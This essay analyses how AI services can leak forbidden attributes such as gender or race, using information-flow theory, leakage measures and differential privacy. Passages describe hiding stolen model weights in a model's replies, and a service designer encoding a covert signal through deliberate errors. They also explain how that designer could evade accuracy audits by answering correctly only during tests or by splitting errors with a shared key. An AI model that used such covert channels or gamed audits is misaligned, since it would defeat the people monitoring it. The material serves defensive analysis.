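Security researchers handle both flows by labeling data. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* gives each file or variable a security class, such as "public" or "secret". The result of a calculation takes the strictest class among its inputs, and the program may store it only in a place whose class is at least as strict. If an assignment depends on a condition, the destination's class must also be at least as strict as the condition's. Suppose gender and the field in line 1 are secret, and the code and the queue are public. Line 2 then breaks the rules because it moves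 a secret into a public field, and line 4 breaks them because it changes a public field under a secret condition.

Denning and Denning showed how a compiler can make these checks before a program runs. No procedure can decide for every program whether it leaks, so their method errs on the side of caution and rejects some harmless programs. For example, it rejects a program even if the line that would leak can never run because it depends on two contradictory conditions. The method does not cover leaks through running time, power consumption or other physical effects.

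### Deliberate release

Many useful programs have to release something about a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* gives the example of a password check, where even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. A program that reports the average of a set of secret salaries also fails noninterference, since changing one salary changes the average. Declassification is a deliberate release of this kind under a stated policy.

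The simplest policies state what a program may release. In "delimited release", which Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, proposed, the programmer marks certain expressions as releasable. If g(a) is the marked expression, the program must satisfy

f(a, x) = f(a′, x) whenever g(a) = g(a′).

If a program is allowed to release only whether a number is odd or even, the recipient may be able to tell 4 from 5 but not 4 from 6.

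Such a policy can still reveal more than its author expected. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits to see gets all 16 digits in four purchases. Averages that are each authorised for release can also disclose an individual salary when combined. If ten salaries average 50,000 and the average rises to 51,000 when an eleventh person joins, the newcomer earns 11 × 51,000 − 10 × 50,000 = 61,000. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left such deductions out of their approach.

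Delimited release also does not account for how hard a deduction is. Suppose the policy lets a program publish an encrypted secret, and no two secrets have the same encrypted form. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the definition then lets the program publish the secret itself, because the encrypted form already determines it mathematically. But a recipient without the key would find it much harder to learn the secret from the encrypted form.

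Sabelfeld and Sands therefore classify policies by what the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The credit card policy specified only what the program releases.

### Attributes that no label fits

Labels work for the six-line program because gender is stored in a single variable. A photograph has no single variable for a person's mood, and the signs of it may appear in the mouth, eyebrows and posture. In a recording, they may appear in pitch, pace and choice of words. Some of the pixels that show mood also determine permitted outputs, such as the landmarks at the corners of the mouth.

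If a developer labeled the whole photograph as secret, every result computed from it would also be secret, including the head angle and the amount of blur, and the service could not return anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the same problem in language models. Nobody can trace which inputs shaped which part of an answer, so developers have to assume that the answer carries every input's label, and soon everything carries every label. *GIF* (2026) instead proposes measuring how strongly each stretch of the input affects the output.

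The developer could also label only an explicit gender variable, but a face-analysis service would then pass the test trivially, because its input is a photograph and there is no gender variable to change. Similarly, a lender's program that uses postcodes as a proxy for race satisfies noninterference for race if it never receives anyone's race.

*An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) applies noninterference to membership of a protected group, but there the group is an input to the program. An auditor can change only that input and run the program again. With a photograph, the auditor would need a picture of the same person with a different race, and it is not clear what else in the picture should change.

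An output satisfies noninterference if the secret has no effect on it. But a recipient can use any statistical association between the two to infer the secret, whatever caused the association. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* similarly distinguishes information flow, which involves causes, from mere information sharing. A ban on revealing race has to cover sharing, because a person whose race is revealed is no better off if the program never had a variable for it.

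### Two kinds of independence

Statistical independence makes "no leak" precise without labels. As before, A is the forbidden attribute and O is what the recipient observes. O leaks nothing about A if

P(O = o | A = a) = P(O = o)

for every output o and every value a that occurs. Each output is then equally likely for men and women, and the mutual information I(A;O) is zero. An auditor can estimate this from a sample of people whose attribute is known, without opening the program.

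An example from a Purdue University lecture shows why probabilities matter. A system combines a secret message bit with a random key bit, and outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Changing the message while holding the key fixed changes the output, so the system fails noninterference. But if the key is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the output, regardless of the message, and a recipient without the key learns nothing about the message. A weaker property called nondeducibility requires only that every message remain possible given the output. This system passes, but it would also pass if the key were 0 in 99% of cases, when the output would almost always equal the message. If the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information between message and output is zero with the fair key and 0.919 bits with the biased one. Requiring independence therefore correctly rules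 out the biased key while allowing the fair one.

Sabelfeld and Myers describe a probabilistic version of noninterference. It compares the probability of each output instead of single outputs, and it classifies both keys correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a version for AI agents, whose answers can vary from run to run, but it still requires a labelled secret.

Full independence is a demanding standard for a service that has to answer questions about people. A weaker condition accepts whatever the correct answer reveals and forbids anything more. If C is the correct answer to the permitted question, the condition is

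P(O = o | A = a, C = c) = P(O = o | C = c).

Among people with the same correct answer, the output must then be unrelated to the attribute. I(A;O|C) measures the excess leakage and is zero exactly when this condition holds. Fairness researchers apply the same two conditions to decisions and call them demographic parity and equalised odds.

In an invented population of 100 men and 100 women, 40 of the men and none of the women have beards. Gender is a forbidden attribute, but a service may answer whether a person has a beard. One beard detector is always right, while another has its results adjusted so that it reports beards equally often for men and women.

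| People | Number | Accurate detector reports a beard | Adjusted detector reports a beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with beards | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Men without beards | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 100 | 0 | 20 |

The accurate detector's output is not fully independent of gender. Anyone it reports as bearded is a man, and its answer gives an average of 0.236 bits of information about gender. But it has no excess leakage, because it outputs only the correct answer.

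The adjusted detector reports a beard for 20% of men and 20% of women, so its output alone reveals nothing about gender. It does this by misclassifying 40 of the 200 people. It also has 0.074 bits of excess leakage, because among people without beards it reports a beard for a fifth of the women and none of the men. A recipient who can see that someone has no beard and receives the answer "beard" therefore knows that the person is a woman. This recipient's background knowledge, K, includes the correct answer.

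Neither condition therefore implies the other in general. But zero excess leakage guarantees full independence if the correct answer is unrelated to the attribute, as it might be for a question about glasses.

Independence given the correct answer, C, is a form of declassification, since it releases C and nothing further about the forbidden attribute, A. Delimited release is stricter in one respect. If C is the only expression the policy releases and there is no public input, the output must be the same for everyone with the same correct answer. The independence condition allows the output to vary among them, for instance with the lighting, as long as the variation is unrelated to gender. Lampson's masking rule follows the same logic as delimited release, because a service cannot encode a message in a bill that is fully determined by the published prices and the customer's order.

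Both independence conditions hold only for a particular population. If just 10% of men had beards, the adjusted detector would report a beard for 5% of men and 20% of women, and its output would reveal gender again. Noninterference does not depend on the population, because it covers every possible input. The condition that uses a correct answer also requires a single correct answer to exist, but "Describe this person" has many acceptable answers. The protection this condition gives also depends on the permitted question. If that question were "Is this person a man?", a service could report gender outright and have no excess leakage.

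### Is noninterference too strong?

Sabelfeld and Myers concede that practical systems cannot always meet noninterference, and Sabelfeld and Sands call it "over-restrictive" for programs that release information on purpose. Early attempts at multilevel security, which separates users by clearance, had similar problems. In an example from a Purdue University lecture, a ship carries secret cargo, and a user without clearance sees an empty ship and tries to load more. Refusing the request would reveal the secret, so the database needs a cover story. Dorothy Denning, who worked on a database model that stored several versions of a fact for users with different clearances, concluded that security models could lead to "dreadful systems that nobody would ever use".

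These cases count against imposing noninterference on a whole system, but it can still be practical for part of one. If a service blacks out every face in a picture before the model receives it, the model's output cannot depend on the blacked-out pixels. Noninterference then holds for those pixels, but not for race, because a person's hands may also show it.

Anyone who settles for a weaker property has to state what it allows the output to reveal. Sabelfeld and Sands propose tests for such definitions, including that a program that declassifies nothing should still satisfy noninterference and that a permitted release must not hide other leaks. Delimited release fails the second test, as the encryption example shows. For an AI service, a usable promise would specify the permitted question, the recipients and how many pictures of one person they may submit. The company with the accurate beard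 detector cannot promise that its output reveals nothing about gender, because the output identifies 40 of the 100 men as male with certainty. It can promise to reveal only whether someone has a beard, and a regulator can then decide whether that is acceptable.

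## How much a permitted output can carry

A beard detector that can return only "yes" or "no" has little room for anything besides its answer. The number of different outputs a service can produce sets a ceiling on what it can leak, whatever the software behind it does. Mutual information is symmetric, so the information that an output O gives about an attribute A can also be written as

I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A).

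H(O|A) cannot be negative, so the leakage is at most H(O), the entropy of the output itself. That entropy is highest when all N possible outputs are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. Therefore

I(A;O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ N.

The ceiling also holds for a recipient with background knowledge, including a code agreed with the designer in advance.

| Permitted output | Possible values | Ceiling in bits |
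|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of three labels | 3 | 1.58 |
| 500 tokens of text, vocabulary of 100,000 words | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,300 |
| Colour image, 512 by 512 pixels | 2⁶²⁹¹⁴⁵⁶ | about 6.3 million |

Each token in the text is chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, so it can carry up to 16.6 bits. The image has 262,144 pixels, each normally stored in 24 bits, with eight each for red, green and blue.

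N is the number of outputs the recipient can tell apart, including outputs that differ only in response time. A yes/no service that sometimes returns an error message has at least three outputs.

Actual leakage can be far below the maximum an output can carry. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. The program's yes/no answer could carry one bit, but it is almost always "no", so on average it reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

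Text that has to read naturally also carries less than 8,300 bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods of hiding a message in a language model's text can embed almost as many bits as the entropy of the response. If the model chose between two equally likely words at every step, 500 words would hold 500 bits.

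### Capacity and the single guess

Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output over all input distributions. With suitable coding, a sender can transmit a long message at any rate below capacity with errors as rare as desired. A noiseless output with N possible values has a capacity of log₂ N bits per use, and noise lowers it.

Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2024), in *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*, describe a survey that asks people whether they have a criminal record. Half of them do. To protect them, the publisher flips each answer with a probability of one in six before releasing it. The capacity of this channel is 0.35 bits per use, so a sender would need about three uses for each bit transmitted reliably. But someone who sees a single released answer can guess whether that person has a record with 83% accuracy, compared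 with 50% without the answer.

Capacity measures a channel's long-run average rate, so it can miss the leak of a very short message such as a binary attribute. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, constructed a channel that has zero capacity but still delivers messages without error. The first bit takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, yet the first four bits arrive within 15 units. They proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which specifies the length of message that may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

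For a recipient who gets one guess, Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring the chance that the guess is right. Before seeing the output, the best guess is the most common value of the attribute. Smith calls its probability the vulnerability, V(A). After seeing the output, the recipient picks the most likely value given that output, and V(A|O) is the average chance of being right. Min-entropy leakage is the ratio of the two, converted to bits:

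L = log₂ [V(A|O) / V(A)].

In the survey, L is log₂(0.833/0.5) = 0.74 bits, twice the mutual information. For GPT-4o's promotion verdicts on the 43 voices, L is log₂(28/23) = 0.28 bits, about four times the mutual information.

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can rank programs differently. In an example adapted from Smith, the secret is a random 64-bit number. One program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. Another always prints the last nine bits. The first has lower mutual information, 8.2 bits against 9. But a recipient of its output can guess the entire secret at least one time in eight, while a recipient of the second program's output has one chance in 2⁵⁵. Min-entropy leakage reflects this danger much better, at about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

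Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when an output reveals useful information about a rare attribute. Suppose 5% of people have an illness, and a service gives a "high" score to 60% of them and to 10% of everyone else. A high score raises the chance of illness from 5% to 24%, which an insurer would find useful. But the best single guess is still "healthy" for everyone, and it is right 95% of the time with or without the score, so min-entropy leakage is zero.

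Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, close this gap with "maximal leakage", which covers a recipient trying to guess anything that depends on the secret. To compute it, one takes each output's highest probability under any value of the attribute, adds these up and takes the base-2 logarithm. In the illness example this gives log₂(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.58 bits. The result does not depend on how common the illness is, so a company can state it without knowing the population. Maximal leakage is never below mutual information, and it also cannot exceed log₂ N.

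### Large secrets and small ones

Under Issa and colleagues' measure, an output that leaks at most ℓ bits multiplies the chance of guessing any secret correctly by at most 2^ℓ. One yes/no answer can therefore at most double that chance. This could raise the chance of picking out one document among a million equally likely ones from one in a million to two in a million, or the chance of guessing someone's gender, if two genders are equally likely, from a half to certainty.

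Limiting a system to small outputs therefore protects large secrets well but barely protects binary attributes. A yes/no answer can raise the chance of correctly guessing a name among 500 equally likely people from 0.2% to 0.4% at most, but it can fully reveal a yes/no fact about that person, such as whether they are pregnant. If the service gives one such answer for each of a million people, it can reveal the gender of all of them.

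A guide to covert channels in *The Rainbow Books*, the US government series that includes the Orange Book, makes a similar point by comparing two systems. One processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. In an hour, the channel would leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and the guide calls this threat negligible. The other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. Even 0.1 bits per second is too fast for this system, because a key would leak in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, a gender recorded as one bit would still leak in 500 seconds.

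The weights of a large AI model are an extreme case of a large secret. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over a company's server and hides the weights in the model's ordinary replies. If the server sends out roughly a terabyte of replies a day, the attacker could steal a one-terabyte model in about a day. The proposed defence reruns the model with the same random seed and checks that it would plausibly have given each reply. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the share of the traffic that the attacker could use to below 0.5%, which would stretch the theft to more than 200 days. The same defence would not protect a binary attribute, which takes only one bit to reveal, because half a per cent of the 8,300 bits in a 500-word reply is still about 40 bits.

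### An error budget for a yes/no answer

A yes/no field can still protect a binary attribute if its answers must be correct. Suppose the field reports whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, and the forbidden attribute is gender. Half the people are women, and half of each gender wear glasses, so a correct answer reveals nothing about gender. To signal gender anyway, the designer makes the service report "glasses" for a fifth of the women who aren't wearing them.

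| Person | Share of people | Service says "glasses" |
|---|---|---|
| Man without glasses | 25% | never |
| Man with glasses | 25% | always |
| Woman without glasses | 25% | a fifth of the time |
| Woman with glasses | 25% | always |

The service is wrong for 5% of the people (a fifth of a quarter). It says "glasses" for 50% of men and 60% of women, so each answer carries an average of 0.007 bits of information about gender. A recipient who guesses "woman" after "glasses" and "man" otherwise is right 55% of the time.

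No scheme with the same error rate can do better. If the service always answered correctly, any rule for guessing gender from its answers would be right half the time. The real answers differ from the correct ones in 5% of cases, so at most 5% of guesses can change from wrong to right. In general, the accuracy of a single guess based on the output can exceed that of a single guess based on the correct answer by at most the error rate. This holds even if the designer and the recipient share a secret code, provided the code gives no clue to the person's gender.

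The limit applies on top of whatever the correct answer reveals. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) calls this baseline leakage and points out that if job titles predict salaries, even perfect privacy in the model cannot remove it. The limit also doesn't help with questions such as "Should this speaker be promoted?" No auditor can look up the correct answer, so a model can favour male voices without making any identifiable error.

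### Many answers about one person

A recipient with many photographs of the same person can combine the answers. Suppose there are 100, taken on different days, and the person wears glasses in each with probability one half, independently of the others. The recipient counts how often the service returns "glasses". The expected count is 50 for a man and 60 for a woman. If the recipient guesses "woman" when the count is 55 or more and "man" otherwise, the guess is right for 82% of men and 87% of women, or about 84% overall.

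A recipient who can see the photographs does much better. The service makes mistakes only about women, so a single wrong answer shows that the correct guess is "woman", and the recipient guesses "man" if there are no wrong answers. The table gives the share of correct guesses for both recipients.

| Answers about one person | Recipient sees only the answers | Recipient can also check them |
|---|---|---|
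| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 63% | 83% |
| 100 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Both recipients start at 55%, so their min-entropy leakage from one answer is the same. Their mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.054 bits for the second, and this difference reflects the excess leakage. This supports the advice in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) to use min-entropy leakage when a recipient sees one output or a few, and mutual information when a channel is used many times.

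Smith found the same difficulty with larger secrets. The questions "Is the password X?" and "Is the number above X?" both have a one-answer leakage of one bit, but they can reveal very different amounts when repeated. Asking the first twenty times rules out at most twenty passwords, or finds the right one by luck. Twenty answers to the second can single out one number among a million, because each answer halves the range.

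Taylor and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of measures that includes mutual information and min-entropy leakage, the remaining protection shrinks exponentially with the number of independent observations. The rate depends on how easily the recipient can tell apart the two least distinguishable values of the secret. In the glasses example, the protection shrinks by only about half a per cent with each further answer.

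Resubmitting a photograph reveals nothing new if the service always gives the same answer for it. A service that added independent random noise to each answer would let the recipient average the noise away by resubmitting the photograph many times.

### Query limits, rounding and accuracy audits

Limiting the number of queries limits how much a recipient can learn. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) shows that if each answer reveals at most ℓ bits, recovering a secret of H bits takes at least H/ℓ queries. Someone who sees only the answers about glasses would need at least 137 of them to be certain of a person's gender. A limit of ten would keep that recipient at 63%, still better than chance. The limit also has to apply to each person photographed rather than to each account, because a customer can open several accounts. But a service that does not identify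 faces cannot easily tell that ten photographs show the same person.

Rounding reduces how much information each answer can carry. A head angle between −90 and 90 degrees, reported to one decimal place, has 1,801 possible values and can carry 10.8 bits. Rounding it to the nearest ten degrees leaves 19 values and 4.2 bits, which is still more than enough to encode a person's gender, but it destroys any code hidden in the last digit. To hide a code in the rounded angles, the designer would have to move some of them by a full ten-degree step, which an auditor could notice unless the true angle was near a rounding boundary.

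Attacks on other kinds of secrets show that rounding achieves little by itself. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that aims to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Earlier attacks relied on the model's confidence scores, so some defences hid or blurred those scores. The new attack used only the final label. It repeatedly made small changes to the input and observed when the label changed, and it worked as well as attacks that had the scores. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) examines a service that grades predictions against hidden correct labels and returns one overall score. Its attacks recover all the labels in a few queries, even when the service rounds the score or adds noise. In one test, 5,000 queries were enough to recover 25,000 labels.

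An accuracy audit limits how much a designer can leak through deliberate errors. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no mistakes, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and one answer about glasses can then raise the accuracy of a guess about gender to at most 51%. The service must not be able to distinguish the audit's requests from ordinary ones, or the designer could make it answer accurately only during the test. Repeated answers also weaken this protection. If the designer concentrates a 1% error rate entirely on women without glasses, a recipient who can check 100 answers against the truth guesses gender correctly 93% of the time, compared with 58% for one who sees only the answers.

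An auditor who knows people's gender can also compare error rates between groups. In the original example, the service is wrong about 10% of women and no men, and a sample of 100 of each would very probably reveal the difference. A designer who shares a secret key with the recipient can hide it by using the key to select half the photographs. The service then makes its mistakes about men in that half and about women in the other. Both groups have an error rate of 5%, and only someone with the key can read the signal. The overall error rate still limits how much that person learns from each answer, so keeping it low protects against collusion more than equalizing the rates does.

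Small outputs make these audits feasible. Issa and colleagues showed that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and also grows as the secret's rarest value becomes rarer. An auditor can collect enough samples for a yes/no field if the attribute is not too rare. No sample would be large enough for unrestricted text of 500 words, which has 100,000⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs.

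## What correct outputs already give away

An accuracy audit limits what a designer can leak through deliberate errors, but a service that makes no errors can still reveal a forbidden attribute. The correct answer may correlate with the attribute, as having a beard does with being male. The permitted output may also include the attribute explicitly. For example, a service with no gender field may still describe a photograph as "a man in a blue shirt".

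### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. Roughly, this standard requires I(A;O|K) to be zero for every person and every attribute, whatever the recipient already knew.

*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful release can meet this standard in general. In its example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. A recipient already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which alone reveals little about her height. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, the recipient learns that Gross is 64 inches tall, even if she is not in the database.

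The general proof rests on four premises:

1. The release is useful. It answers questions whose answers the recipient could not predict. Dwork and Naor call the list of answers the utility vector, w.
2. There is something to protect. Someone with the whole database could almost always find a sensitive fact y, written as ℓ bits, whose disclosure would be a privacy breach.
3. The release is safe on its own. A recipient without outside knowledge has only a small probability, μ, of producing such a fact from it.
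4. Recipients may have outside knowledge, and the database's owner does not control what it is.

The proof then constructs a piece of outside knowledge that reveals y only when combined with the release. If w is unpredictable enough (its min-entropy must be somewhat above 3ℓ bits), a standard procedure can turn it into an ℓ-bit string r that looks random to anyone who does not know w. The outside knowledge consists of instructions for computing r from w and a copy of y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. This copy looks random without the release, but someone who has the release knows w and can therefore compute r, reverse the flips and read y.

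With the release, the recipient succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the chance that the database holds no such secret. Without it, the probability is at most μ + ε + 2^−ℓ, where ε measures how far r is from truly random. All these terms can be small, so success can depend almost entirely on the release. Adding noise does not prevent the leak if most of the answers remain correct, because a version of the construction corrects for errors.

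The same trick works against a one-bit interface. Suppose the service that reports whether someone wears glasses is always right. Its answer alone gives zero bits about gender, because half of the women and half of the men wear glasses. Suppose a third party also tells the recipient that the person is either a woman with glasses or a man without them. This hint alone gives zero bits about gender too, but combined with the service's answer it reveals the person's gender. I(A;O) is therefore zero, while I(A;O|K) is one bit.

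The third party already knew the person's gender and could have said it directly. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived". Their theorem rules out an unconditional promise that nobody will learn anything about anyone from an output, but it does not show that ordinary recipients learn much from ordinary releases.

Encryption can meet a standard similar to Dalenius's because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not. A database can't separate the two this way, because the person it is meant to inform is also the person who might pry. Releasing nothing would meet Dalenius's standard, so the obstacle is that the database has to be useful.

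### The reply from differential privacy

Dwork and Naor recommend a relative guarantee instead, called differential privacy. Let M be a program that adds randomness to the statistics it publishes, and let D₁ and D₂ be databases that are identical except that one includes an extra person. M is ε-differentially private (this ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the one above) if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

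Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, joining the database multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105. If an insurer who consults the statistics would have a 10% chance of rejecting someone who didn't join, joining raises that chance to at most about 11%. The guarantee is weaker for groups, and for 20 people the factor is e², or about 7.4. The guarantee also doesn't prevent the disclosure in the height example, because Gross's height still follows from a slightly noisy average whether or not she took part.

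Defenders of differential privacy do not regard this as a flaw. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) give the example of smoking in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a statement whose ten signatories include Dwork and Naor. Research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The research was complete before he was born, so it cannot have violated his privacy. To say otherwise, they write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection to any test that compares what someone knew before and after a release.

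A dispute about predicting race prompted the statement. Another research team had used US census data to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older kind. The team concluded that the new method might not protect privacy universally. Bun and colleagues replied that it had worked as intended, because it preserved a pattern in the population without exposing any respondent's census answers.

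That is a good defence of the census, but it is little help to anyone who wants to prevent the inference itself. Differential privacy protects the people whose records helped build a predictor, but not the people the predictor is later used on, whom a ban on inferring race is meant to protect. Bun and colleagues add that such a prediction is not really about the individual, since it changes when she moves house or changes her name. This argument is much weaker for predictions from an x-ray or a face, because neither changes when she moves or takes a new name.

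Experiments also show that one kind of protection can exist without the other. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) studied chest x-rays with three image models. It measured how easily a simple probe could read a patient's sex, race and age from the models' internal numbers, and how easily an attacker could tell whether that patient's x-rays had helped train a diagnostic classifier built on those numbers. On CheXpert, a public x-ray collection, the two measurements were almost unrelated, with all 72 tested associations statistically equivalent to zero. Erasing the demographic information that linear probes can read did not make it any harder to tell who was in the training data.

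### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from an x-ray, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that standard image-recognition networks can. The networks were trained on images labelled with patients' self-reported race. The paper scores them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient from a group gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still did well on images from other hospitals.

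Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation and found none. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave only 0.65. Removing bone-density information from the x-rays left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

Degrading the picture was not a practical defence either. One ninth of an x-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole, and the AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels. Blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and predictions were better than chance even from images of 4 by 4 pixels.

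Medical networks also overlearn race when trained for something else. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained a network only to detect disease in chest x-rays. A probe they trained on the network's internal numbers predicted race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They warn that if such a model misdiagnosed every Black patient, radiologists could not tell from the same images.

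Other researchers doubt that the signal always comes from the body. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier findings that a count of an x-ray's grey levels is enough to identify race, and that the position in which staff take the x-ray contributes a lot. In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and that the race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The networks appeared to infer race from other traits that differ between racial groups. Such a signal may disappear at another hospital, but where it exists, a recipient can still use it to infer race.

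How much a tissue sample reveals about a patient's demographics varies widely by organ. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million microscope slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients in one New York hospital system. Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.828 for predicting sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. For sex, it reached 0.970 in stomach tissue. For race, it was highest in skin, at 0.793, and close to chance in the pancreas, at 0.526.

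Differences in diagnosis explain part of this. When Chen and colleagues trained their models on groups of patients with similar diagnoses, the figure for sex in stomach tissue fell to 0.865 and the figure for race in skin to 0.728. The x-ray models also worked on images from unfamiliar hospitals, but these models have not been tested that way, since all the slides came from the same hospital system.

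Outputs other than images can also reveal forbidden attributes. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Face templates

A face-recognition system usually converts each photograph into a template, a list of perhaps 128 or 512 numbers, and compares templates rather than photographs. Two templates of the same person are similar. Templates are meant to establish identity, and a system that stores only templates may seem to contain no other information about the people in it.

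In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to read 113 attributes from templates made by two widely used systems, FaceNet and ArcFace. It predicted 74 of them with more than 90% accuracy when allowed to skip the half of the cases it was least sure about. The table gives its balanced accuracy on all cases for attributes that resemble six of the seven fields Microsoft withdrew. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for people with and without the attribute, so guessing gives 50%. The photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures.

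| Withdrawn field | Attribute tested | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Age | Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smile | Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Facial hair | No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Hair | Blond | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Makeup | Heavy makeup | 90.1% | 88.7% |

Terhörst and colleagues did not test Microsoft's own templates. They tested race on a second collection, where accuracy for the labels Asian, White and Black was 95% to 97% with FaceNet but only 63% to 74% with ArcFace. These figures are less reliable because another program produced the labels and the team discarded about half of them as unclear.

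A smile or a pair of glasses doesn't help to recognise someone on another day, so a better template might leave them out. But *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) proves that a template cannot identify people perfectly and also be independent of their gender. Let R be the template, Y the person's identity and C their gender. If R determines Y, and Y determines C, then R determines C, so H(C|R) = 0. If R were instead independent of C, H(C|R) would equal H(C), which is above zero whenever both genders occur.

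The proof assumes that the recipient can look up the gender of everyone the template might identify. Someone with fewer records may learn much less. Öztürk and colleagues tested attackers who had gender-labelled templates of some people and had to guess the gender of others. On unmodified ArcFace templates, a neural network was right 95.8% of the time. After the templates were transformed with TEMPER, the researchers' method, the best attacker was right at most 52.5% of the time, and the system still recognised 82.4% of matching pairs. The best earlier method recognised 76.7% at that level of protection. But an attacker who has a labelled template of the same person can match the two and read off the gender.

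As in Song and Shmatikov's experiments, testing with a weak probe made the templates look safer than they were. A standard method of erasing gender from templates lowered a linear attacker's score from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the neural network scored 96.0% on the same erased templates.

### Recipients with general-purpose models

All these attackers needed labelled examples and some skill. A recipient can now ask a model that accepts text and images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, built a test called PRISM from more than 500 invented social media users, each with posts and computer-generated images. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, tried to infer 12 attributes of each user, first from text alone and then with the images. GPT-4o and a version of Qwen scored the answers from 0 to 100 against the true profiles, so GPT-4o helped grade its own answers.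 The table shows averages over the six models.

| Attribute | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.53 | 92.92 |
| Age | 7.19 | 43.99 |
| Religious belief | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Health | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The jump for sex overstates what the images added. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 18.53 from text suggests that the models often gave no usable answer. Some of the rise probably came from the models answering more often. Generated images may also show a user's sex more plainly than real snapshots do. Health and religion are more troubling in one respect, because the models often inferred them from ordinary posts without any images.

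The people who write such posts are poor judges of what they reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight personal attributes a language model could infer from each. Participants chose the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. When they were told the answer and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT succeeded in 50%. One text mentioned a ghost in the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT changed this to "a famous palace", but a model could still infer that the writer was in Munich because the text also mentioned an executed monarch and ornate halls.

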